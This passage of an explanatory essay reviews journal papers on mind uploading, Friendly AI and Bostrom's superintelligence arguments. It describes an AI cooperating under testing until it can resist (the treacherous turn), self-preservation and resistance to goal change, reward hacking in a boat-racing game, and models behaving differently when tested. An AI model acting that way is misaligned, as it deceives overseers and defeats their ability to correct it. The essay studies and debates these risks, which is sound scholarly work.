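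Walker thinks backup copies and vastly greater intelligence could be worth that loss. The wager depends on these being benefits, but he says that arguing for this is beyond the scope of his paper. The stroke case does not help here, because refusing the replica leaves you badly damaged, whereas Agar's typical candidate is healthy and has centuries ahead. Walker and Agar thank each other and Blackford in their acknowledgments, so they probably knew where they disagreed.

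### Shores on emulation as an experiment

Corry Shores, then at the Catholic University of Leuven, was interested in what philosophers could learn from trying to emulate a brain. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores 2011) begins with a 2008 "roadmap" to whole brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who propose to scan a brain in fine detail, program the local rules by which its parts change, and let thought arise from the whole. Shores compares this to modelling a swarm of gnats. Programmers would copy how one gnat reacts to others, run thousands of copies, and expect the swarm's behaviour to appear by itself.

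He thinks such a project could provide evidence on three matters:

- **Whether the mind is emergent.** If copying low-level activity produced a mind, this would support the idea that minds emerge from such activity and can run on different hardware. Repeated failure, despite ample computing power, would favour Todd Feinberg's view that the brain's layers work together and none rises above the rest. Programmers might then need to understand the whole brain before they could program its parts.
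- **Whether emulation needs analog hardware.** Digital computers handle quantities in steps, but the intervals between nerve impulses can vary continuously. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that noise limits the precision of any analog system, so sufficiently fine digital steps would do as well. Shores answers that the noise may itself be useful, citing research by A. F. Murray in which analog noise helped artificial neural networks to learn.
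- **Whether neural randomness rules out a full emulation.** Some of the brain's noise may be what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called "wild", with extreme events far more common than a bell curve predicts and each event affecting later ones. An emulation of a particular person could then drift away from the original.

Shores explains the problem with randomness using the example of copying a slot machine. A copy that always gave the same results as the original would make the original predictable, while a copy that was just as unpredictable would give different results. He concludes that an attempt to emulate someone's brain might produce "an entirely different person altogether".

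This conclusion is too strong. Chance affects ordinary brains too, and a woman whose neurons had fired a little differently last night would still be the same person this morning. Randomness is a good reason to expect an emulation and its original to diverge, which Walker's account already allows for, but it does not show that they were different people to begin with.

The proposed test of emergence has a more serious problem. Shores draws on the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that a machine has a mind like ours if its states correspond functionally to those of a human brain. Searle denies this, so an emulation that passed the test would not remove Agar's doubt. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because a poor scan or missing brain chemistry could cause it even if Feinberg were wrong.

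Shores's experiment still depends on technology that does not exist. In 2009 Henry Markram, of the Blue Brain Project, wrongly predicted that a simulation of the entire human brain would be possible within ten years. Cogburn, in *The Simulation That Failed*, a blog post that cites material from 2025, reports that optimism has waned since then and that researchers no longer expect complete uploading in the near future. Cogburn also cites the neuroscientist Dobromir Rahnev, whose guess is that it might not happen for 200 years or so.

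### Bodies, preserved brains and the treatment of uploads

Also in the 2011 issue, Mark Coeckelbergh questioned the benefits that Walker took for granted. According to the abstract in Philosophy of Science Portal's *Articles from the Journal of Evolution and Technology*, he argued that minds need bodies and that posthumans would still depend on others, face new forms of disease and death, and be psychologically and socially vulnerable. If he is right, a successful upload is worth less than Kurzweil supposes. Agar could have used this point, since his table lists freedom from disease among the rewards of uploading.

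Unlike Sorgner's article, the 2011 papers did not receive a set of commentaries in JET, but the journal returned to mind uploading several times. It published "Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety", by Charl Linssen and Pieter Lemmens, in July 2016 and Shimon Edelman's "Identity, Immortality, Happiness: Pick Two" in February 2018. The subjects of both papers bear on how much an uploaded life would be worth, which is only a guess in Agar's wager.

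In January 2016 JET also published an article by Nuno Martins, Wolfram Erlhagen and Robert Freitas on using tiny robots to map the human brain's connections. The article is relevant to Walker's assumption that a scan could capture what matters.

Michael Cerullo's "The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation" appeared that March. Preservation matters to the wager because Agar makes an exception for people who are dying. Someone whose brain is already in storage has no centuries of healthy life to lose, so even a small chance of revival as an emulation could be worth taking.

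In October 2019, Soenke Ziesche and Roman Yampolskiy published "Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates". A 20% chance that uploads are unconscious may be a good reason not to become one, but it is a poor reason to mistreat an existing upload, because there is still an 80% chance that it can suffer.

### From the journal to *Intelligence Unbound*

*Intelligence Unbound* (2014), which Blackford edited with the Australian science fiction writer and critic Damien Broderick, brought together new and existing work on uploaded and machine minds. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, four chapters are about advanced AI and the other seventeen are largely about uploading. The reviewer found this balance curious and suggested that people may assume copying a working brain is easier than designing a mind from scratch.

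Agar and Walker both wrote chapters on uploading for the book, three years after their papers in JET. The book also included work from outside the journal, such as Chalmers's chapter, an excerpt from a 2010 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The clearest case of reuse from JET is Goertzel and Pitt's paper on making open-source AGI friendly, which appeared in the minds and machines issue.

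## What the journal published on superintelligence and the singularity

Uploading is one supposed route to a mind far more capable than a human one. Another is to write such a mind as software, and JET's main papers on this second route in Blackford's time were about whether the machine would treat people well. Most contributors he published on the subject were less worried than Bostrom, who had analysed existential risks in the journal in 2002.

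### Goertzel and Pitt on improving the odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for AI, introduced the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI that acts to benefit humans, and discussed designs that developers could prove to be Friendly. Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were building an open-source AGI system called OpenCog, thought such a guarantee was not achievable.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, gave several reasons not to expect a proof that an AI will always behave well. A proof would need a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalize human morality. It would probably also need major advances in several branches of mathematics. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, someone would have to describe the physical world formally too, without a complete theory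 of physics. These are good reasons, but they do not rule out proofs of narrower properties, such as that a program cannot alter a particular part of its own code.

Goertzel and Pitt leaned towards open development, in which anyone can read and reuse the code, though they admitted this was an intuition. Outsiders can find faults in public code that a closed team would miss. A closed team may also be less secure than it looks, because a member could defect or an outside power could seize the work.

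The obvious danger of openness is that terrorists could copy the code. Goertzel and Pitt replied that terrorist groups make little use of the plentiful dangerous knowledge already public, apparently because their members seldom have the skill to turn published research into working technology. They conceded that nobody could say how much protection this lack of skill provided. The protection also weakens as AI improves, since a capable AI could supply the missing skill.

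They expected any government ban on AGI research to fail, whether it came before or after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is close. Before such a moment, lawmakers would have to distinguish AGI from the narrow AI already used in search engines, trading systems and military planning. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for this purpose but reached no definite conclusion. Even if lawmakers found a definition, they could hardly stop a hedge fund's programmer from replacing an approved statistical method with a better learning algorithm.

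Goertzel and Pitt argued that after the Sputnik moment, the benefits of AGI would be so obvious that some countries would refuse to give them up. Research would advance quickly while diplomats negotiated, and a secret AGI project would be much harder to detect than a nuclear test. A widely ignored ban could be worse than none if it left the work to governments that cared less about ethics. They allowed one exception, which was that countries might have time to agree on a treaty if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment.

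Nearly all of this counts against a total ban. It counts much less against inspections or conditions on releasing a product, which do not require anyone to stop work.

Three of the nine proposals concern how developers should build and teach an AGI. Goertzel and Pitt wanted it to be able to learn ethics in the ways people do, including from remembered cases, habit, sympathy and explicit reasoning. Human players would teach an OpenCog character in a shared game world, rewarding or reproaching its choices and explaining why. They would not teach it abstract ideas of justice until it had learned to share. Goertzel and Pitt did not want to model the system's goals on those of humans, however, because people with great power often abuse it. They wanted a few stable top-level goals from which the AGI would derive the rest.

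Another four would keep the AGI in close contact with people and with other AGIs. It should improve itself slowly and be built to want to consult others as it does so. The paper calls this almost the opposite of confining an AI in a sealed environment. The AGI should also learn from the internet and from many different people.

Yudkowsky had proposed that a program work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt preferred that people do this themselves, through long discussions between opponents like those that helped South Africans plan a peaceful end to apartheid. Finally, they suggested that a community of AGIs with similar ethics could correct a member that went wrong, but accepted that this would fail if one AGI suddenly became far more powerful than the others.

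The last two proposals are that researchers should develop ethical theory alongside the software and start serious AGI work soon. Goertzel and Pitt argued that the same ideas would produce faster progress on the better computers available ten years later, so an early start would give ethics more time to keep up. This is the paper's weakest argument, because starting early does nothing to slow the work once better computers arrive, and early successes attract money that speeds it up. Goertzel and Pitt themselves expected exciting results to bring more resources into AGI, though they thought some would go to ethics.

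### Cox on ethics as negotiation

Goertzel and Pitt explained how an AGI might learn ethics but said less about which ethics it should learn. John Gray Cox, of the College of the Atlantic, took up that question in a response published in November 2015, *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*. He argued that the usual ethical theories are a poor guide for machines because they expect a single judge to work out the answer alone from a principle.

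Cox's example comes from Michael Sandel's course on justice at Harvard. A doctor has four patients who each need a new organ, and a healthy patient who could supply all of them. One student proposed taking the organs from one of the four, who would die anyway, to save the other three. Sandel replied that this spoiled the point of the example. Cox thought teachers should encourage this kind of thinking, because the student had changed the problem instead of accepting a choice between two bad answers.

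Cox therefore wanted AGIs to learn from negotiators, who look for options that every side can accept. He proposed replacing the Golden Rule with a "Rainbow Rule" of treating others as they want to be treated. He conceded that it works better as a guideline than as a rule, since people's wishes conflict and two parties can agree on something that harms a third.

Cox's argument relies on the weak premise that a superintelligence would want to negotiate. Cox himself recalled that the ancient Athenians demanded the surrender of the weaker island of Melos without offering any moral justification. The Rainbow Rule doesn't solve the original problem of getting an AGI to care what people want, because an AGI that follows the rule already cares.

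Cox also drafted a US bill. Applicants for federal AI research money would have to describe how their project might affect the chances of friendly and "wise" AI, and report at the end on how accurate that description was. Agencies would spend at least 1% of their research funds on the ethical and social side of AI. The bill would ban nothing and would not need a definition of AGI, so it avoids Goertzel and Pitt's main objections to legislation, but it would not cover privately funded work.

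### Goertzel's review of Bostrom

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these worries to a much wider public. Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the journal *Futures* and judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier work on long-term AI risk.

The book relies on two ideas from an earlier paper. As Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defined it, the orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom's argument then runs:

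1. An AI roughly as capable as a human could improve itself, and each improvement would help it make the next, so superintelligence might follow quickly.
2. Great intelligence would not by itself give the machine humane goals.
3. Whatever its goals were, it would probably have reason to protect itself and gather resources, including those that people need.
4. Tests might not reveal the danger, because a weak AI with bad goals could cooperate until it was strong enough to stop. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.
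5. People should therefore learn how to control a superintelligence before anyone builds one.

In Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, even though it doesn't hate them.

In *Superintelligence* (2015), a 33-page review article with the same main title as the book, Goertzel agreed with more of the book's argument than his tone suggests. (The article appeared in 25(2), though its header wrongly gives volume 24.) He accepted that superintelligence is probably possible, that self-improving software is a likely route to it, and that its behaviour will be hard for people to predict, but he doubted that it would probably exterminate humanity. He also thought Yudkowsky had anticipated almost every large idea in the book.

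In summarizing the shared position, Goertzel mistakenly attributes to both men the view that a self-modifying AI will probably lose its original goals. Bostrom argues that an AI would try to preserve its goals, as Goertzel reports later in the same article. Goertzel himself expects them to change.

Goertzel complained that Bostrom shows catastrophe is possible and then writes as if it were probable. The orthogonality thesis concerns only what could exist in principle. Goertzel wrote that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He argued that real AIs will not be random picks from all possible minds, because people will design and teach them.

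The complaint is fair if the paperclip example is read as a forecast, because Bostrom gives no strong reason to think that engineers will build a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Goertzel went further and thought it very unlikely that a system so intelligent would keep such a stupid goal.

Bostrom's best reply is that the paperclips stand for any goal that leaves out something people need. Even if engineers chose a sensible goal, they could specify it badly, and a sufficiently powerful machine would then exploit the gap. The machine's intelligence would not necessarily correct the mistake, because it would judge any change of goal by the goal it already had, and giving up on paperclips would mean fewer paperclips. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, supports part of this reply by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically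 possible, though this does not make them likely.

Even an unlikely catastrophe can justify caution, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives. Goertzel answered that AGI might also save lives by protecting people from engineered diseases and other weapons. If it added one percentage point to the risk of extinction but removed two points of risk from other technologies, building it would be safer than never building it. Bostrom could accept that calculation and still argue that waiting for a solution to the control problem would be even safer. Neither man had evidence for the numbers, and Goertzel, who criticized Bostrom for relying on intuition, admitted that his own conclusion also relied on it.

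**Reward-maximizing AI.** Goertzel also objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat a fault of one kind of AI as a fault of all AI. They picture a system that maximizes a reward, as in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions. Told to "make us smile", such a system might paralyse people's faces into permanent smiles. Goertzel thought an AI could instead absorb human values through long contact with people, without any single formula to exploit.

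Goertzel drew on the idea of "open-ended intelligence", developed by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. On this view, an intelligent system has no fixed purpose and revises its goals as it develops, much as a child takes up new interests while growing up. Such a system might make paperclips for a while, but it would not be bound to that goal permanently. Goertzel added that AIs that created successors unlike themselves would probably outcompete those that preserved their goals.

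This objection weakens the paperclip example but not the wider worry. A mind that lost interest in paperclips might take up something equally bad for people, and nothing in open-ended intelligence inclines it towards human welfare. Learning values from people also has problems. In an answer for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky described an AI that learns from examples of happy, smiling humans and may draw the wrong lesson. Goertzel accepted that an AI could learn the wrong lessons or take a treacherous turn.

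His own project also complicates the objection. He described OpenCog as far more goal-driven than any human being, and in 2012 he and Pitt wanted its top-level goals to be stable. By 2015 he saw initial goals as scaffolding that a superintelligence would probably leave behind. If so, stable goals would protect people only during the early stages.

The two sides also disagreed about who should develop advanced AI. Bostrom considered an international project whose scientists might have to live in isolation, with one vetted channel to the outside world. Goertzel thought this unrealistic and possibly dangerous, and quoted the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called it "the highway to tyranny". He preferred open-source development, for much the same reasons as in 2012. In his acknowledgments, he thanked an anonymous referee for suggestions that considerably improved the article, and called this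 a rare case of useful refereeing.

### Teaching machines to be good

Two months later JET published a shorter paper, *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence*. Agar (2016) agreed that nobody knew how to control a superintelligence but thought it reasonable to expect a solution. He compared the problem to making a longer-lasting battery for electric cars, which engineers cannot yet do but know roughly how to approach. He contrasted it with fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous, which nobody has any idea how to do. Like Goertzel, he thought Bostrom had shown only that a hostile superintelligence would be hard to stop, not that one was likely to arise.

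Agar's optimism depends on the difference between knowing things and acting on them. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar expected machines to become capable agents gradually, so that the first ones with bad goals would be clumsy and easy to catch. For example, a cancer-research system that decided to give people cancer would arouse suspicion as soon as it began recommending tobacco and sunbeds. He thought programmers could then correct the system more successfully than parents correct teenagers, because programmers can rewrite its code.

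The weakest premise is that bad goals will be apparent early. An AI that understood its own weakness would have a reason to behave well under observation. Agar does not address this possibility, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. The battery comparison has a related problem, because engineers can measure how far a car travels, but good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of how an AI will behave once it no longer needs to cooperate.

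Agar accepted that some risk of extinction would remain, and compared it to the small risk of a heart attack on a morning jog. But joggers choose to risk their own lives, whereas AI research puts everyone at risk. He was also more cautious in his wager against uploading, where he thought a modest chance of death was reason enough to refuse. The two positions are consistent only if AI research offers much larger benefits for a much smaller risk, and he gave no figures for either. He thanked Blackford, among others, for comments on earlier versions.

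In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, published in the same issue, Goertzel (2016) proposed two theses to rival Bostrom's. The Value Learning Thesis is that an AGI that people teach interactively as its intelligence rises towards the human level will probably adopt human values genuinely. The Value Evolution Thesis is that if such an AGI then repeatedly modifies itself, it will end up in roughly the same condition as a population of humans who keep increasing their own intelligence.

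Goertzel developed these ideas partly in response to Richard Loosemore, who in 2014 attacked the idea of an AI "nanny" that keeps people happy with a drip of dopamine. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) admitted that he had missed Loosemore's point at first but had come to think it important.

The doubtful word in the Value Learning Thesis is "genuine", because an AI can learn what its teachers want to hear without coming to want the same things. A subtler difficulty is that an AI that already has some preferences may have a motive to influence which values it learns next. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), Armstrong analysed this problem and described an "indifferent" agent that would avoid it. He cited Goertzel and Pitt among those who had proposed teaching values during development. Goertzel had little practical evidence to offer, since OpenCog, as he described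 it in *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), was a complete design with only a partial implementation.

Even if the Value Evolution Thesis is true, it would reassure only people who trust what radically enhanced humans would become. Agar had argued in *Humanity's End* that such humans might not share our values at all, so he could accept the thesis and take it as a warning.

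### Paralysis, terrorism and enhanced children

Joseph Corabi's *Superintelligent AI and Skepticism* (2017) offered a more surprising reason for optimism: a superintelligence could become paralysed by philosophical doubt. Sceptics ask how we know that the world outside our minds is real, or that the future will resemble the past. People rarely have a good answer, but they carry on anyway. Corabi argued that a superintelligence might lack the psychological quirks that let humans do this, and that its intelligence might not help it answer the sceptic.

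The weakest premise is that an agent must settle such doubts before it acts. A machine could assign probabilities and choose the action with the best expected result. Even if it is probably dreaming, it can plan for the case in which it is awake, because its choices may matter very little in a dream. Paralysis is also an unreliable safeguard because developers would have good reason to fix or discard a system that froze.

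Phil Torres's "Agential Risks: A Comprehensive Introduction" (August 2016) turned from dangerous technologies to the agents who might use them. A technology can end civilization only if some agent uses it, by malice or by mistake, and Torres argued that scholars had neglected the agents. Agar had a similar concern, and thought malicious people in control of knowledgeable but clumsy AIs were a more realistic danger than the AIs themselves. The premise that studying such people would reveal much in advance is doubtful, because very few people have ever wanted to destroy humanity, and past cases are a poor guide to what a similar person could do with much better tools.

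Few of the titles that the Journal of Evolution and Technology (JET) published under Blackford mention the singularity. One that does is Woody Evans's "Singularity Terrorism" (August 2013), listed in the journal's contents as a five-page paper on military strategy in response to terrorism and technology. Evans had surveyed "militarized transhumanism" for JET in 2007, before Blackford became editor.

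Matthew Lucas's "Baby Steps to Superintelligence" (June 2012) concerned children and neuroprosthetics, devices that connect to the nervous system. Its subject suggests a route to superintelligence through people instead of separate machines. Goertzel, following Kurzweil, thought a "machine takeover" would look quite different if humans were gradually becoming the machines. The problem of control would then become a problem about enhancement, and parents would make the first decisions for children too young to consent.

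### The arguments in 2026

Goertzel and Pitt have so far been right that governments would not ban AGI research, but their doubts about definitions have held up less well, because lawmakers have found ways to regulate powerful AI without first agreeing on a test for AGI. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the United States, bills to regulate frontier AI are before Congress, but none has become law. These measures mostly stop short of the research ban that Goertzel and Pitt thought impossible, so they do not refute the argument about international competition.

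Goertzel's argument that the danger is limited to reward-maximizing systems is less reassuring now that leading developers use reinforcement learning to train their strongest models. In 2016, OpenAI used this method to train a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in one place, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race, which illustrates Bostrom's worry on a very small scale. Today's language models are less like simple reward-maximizers because developers first train them on huge amounts of human writing, which is a little closer to the long contact with people that Goertzel had in mind. But these models can behave differently when they detect a test, which gives some reason to doubt Agar's expectation that people would notice an AI's bad conduct in time to correct it.
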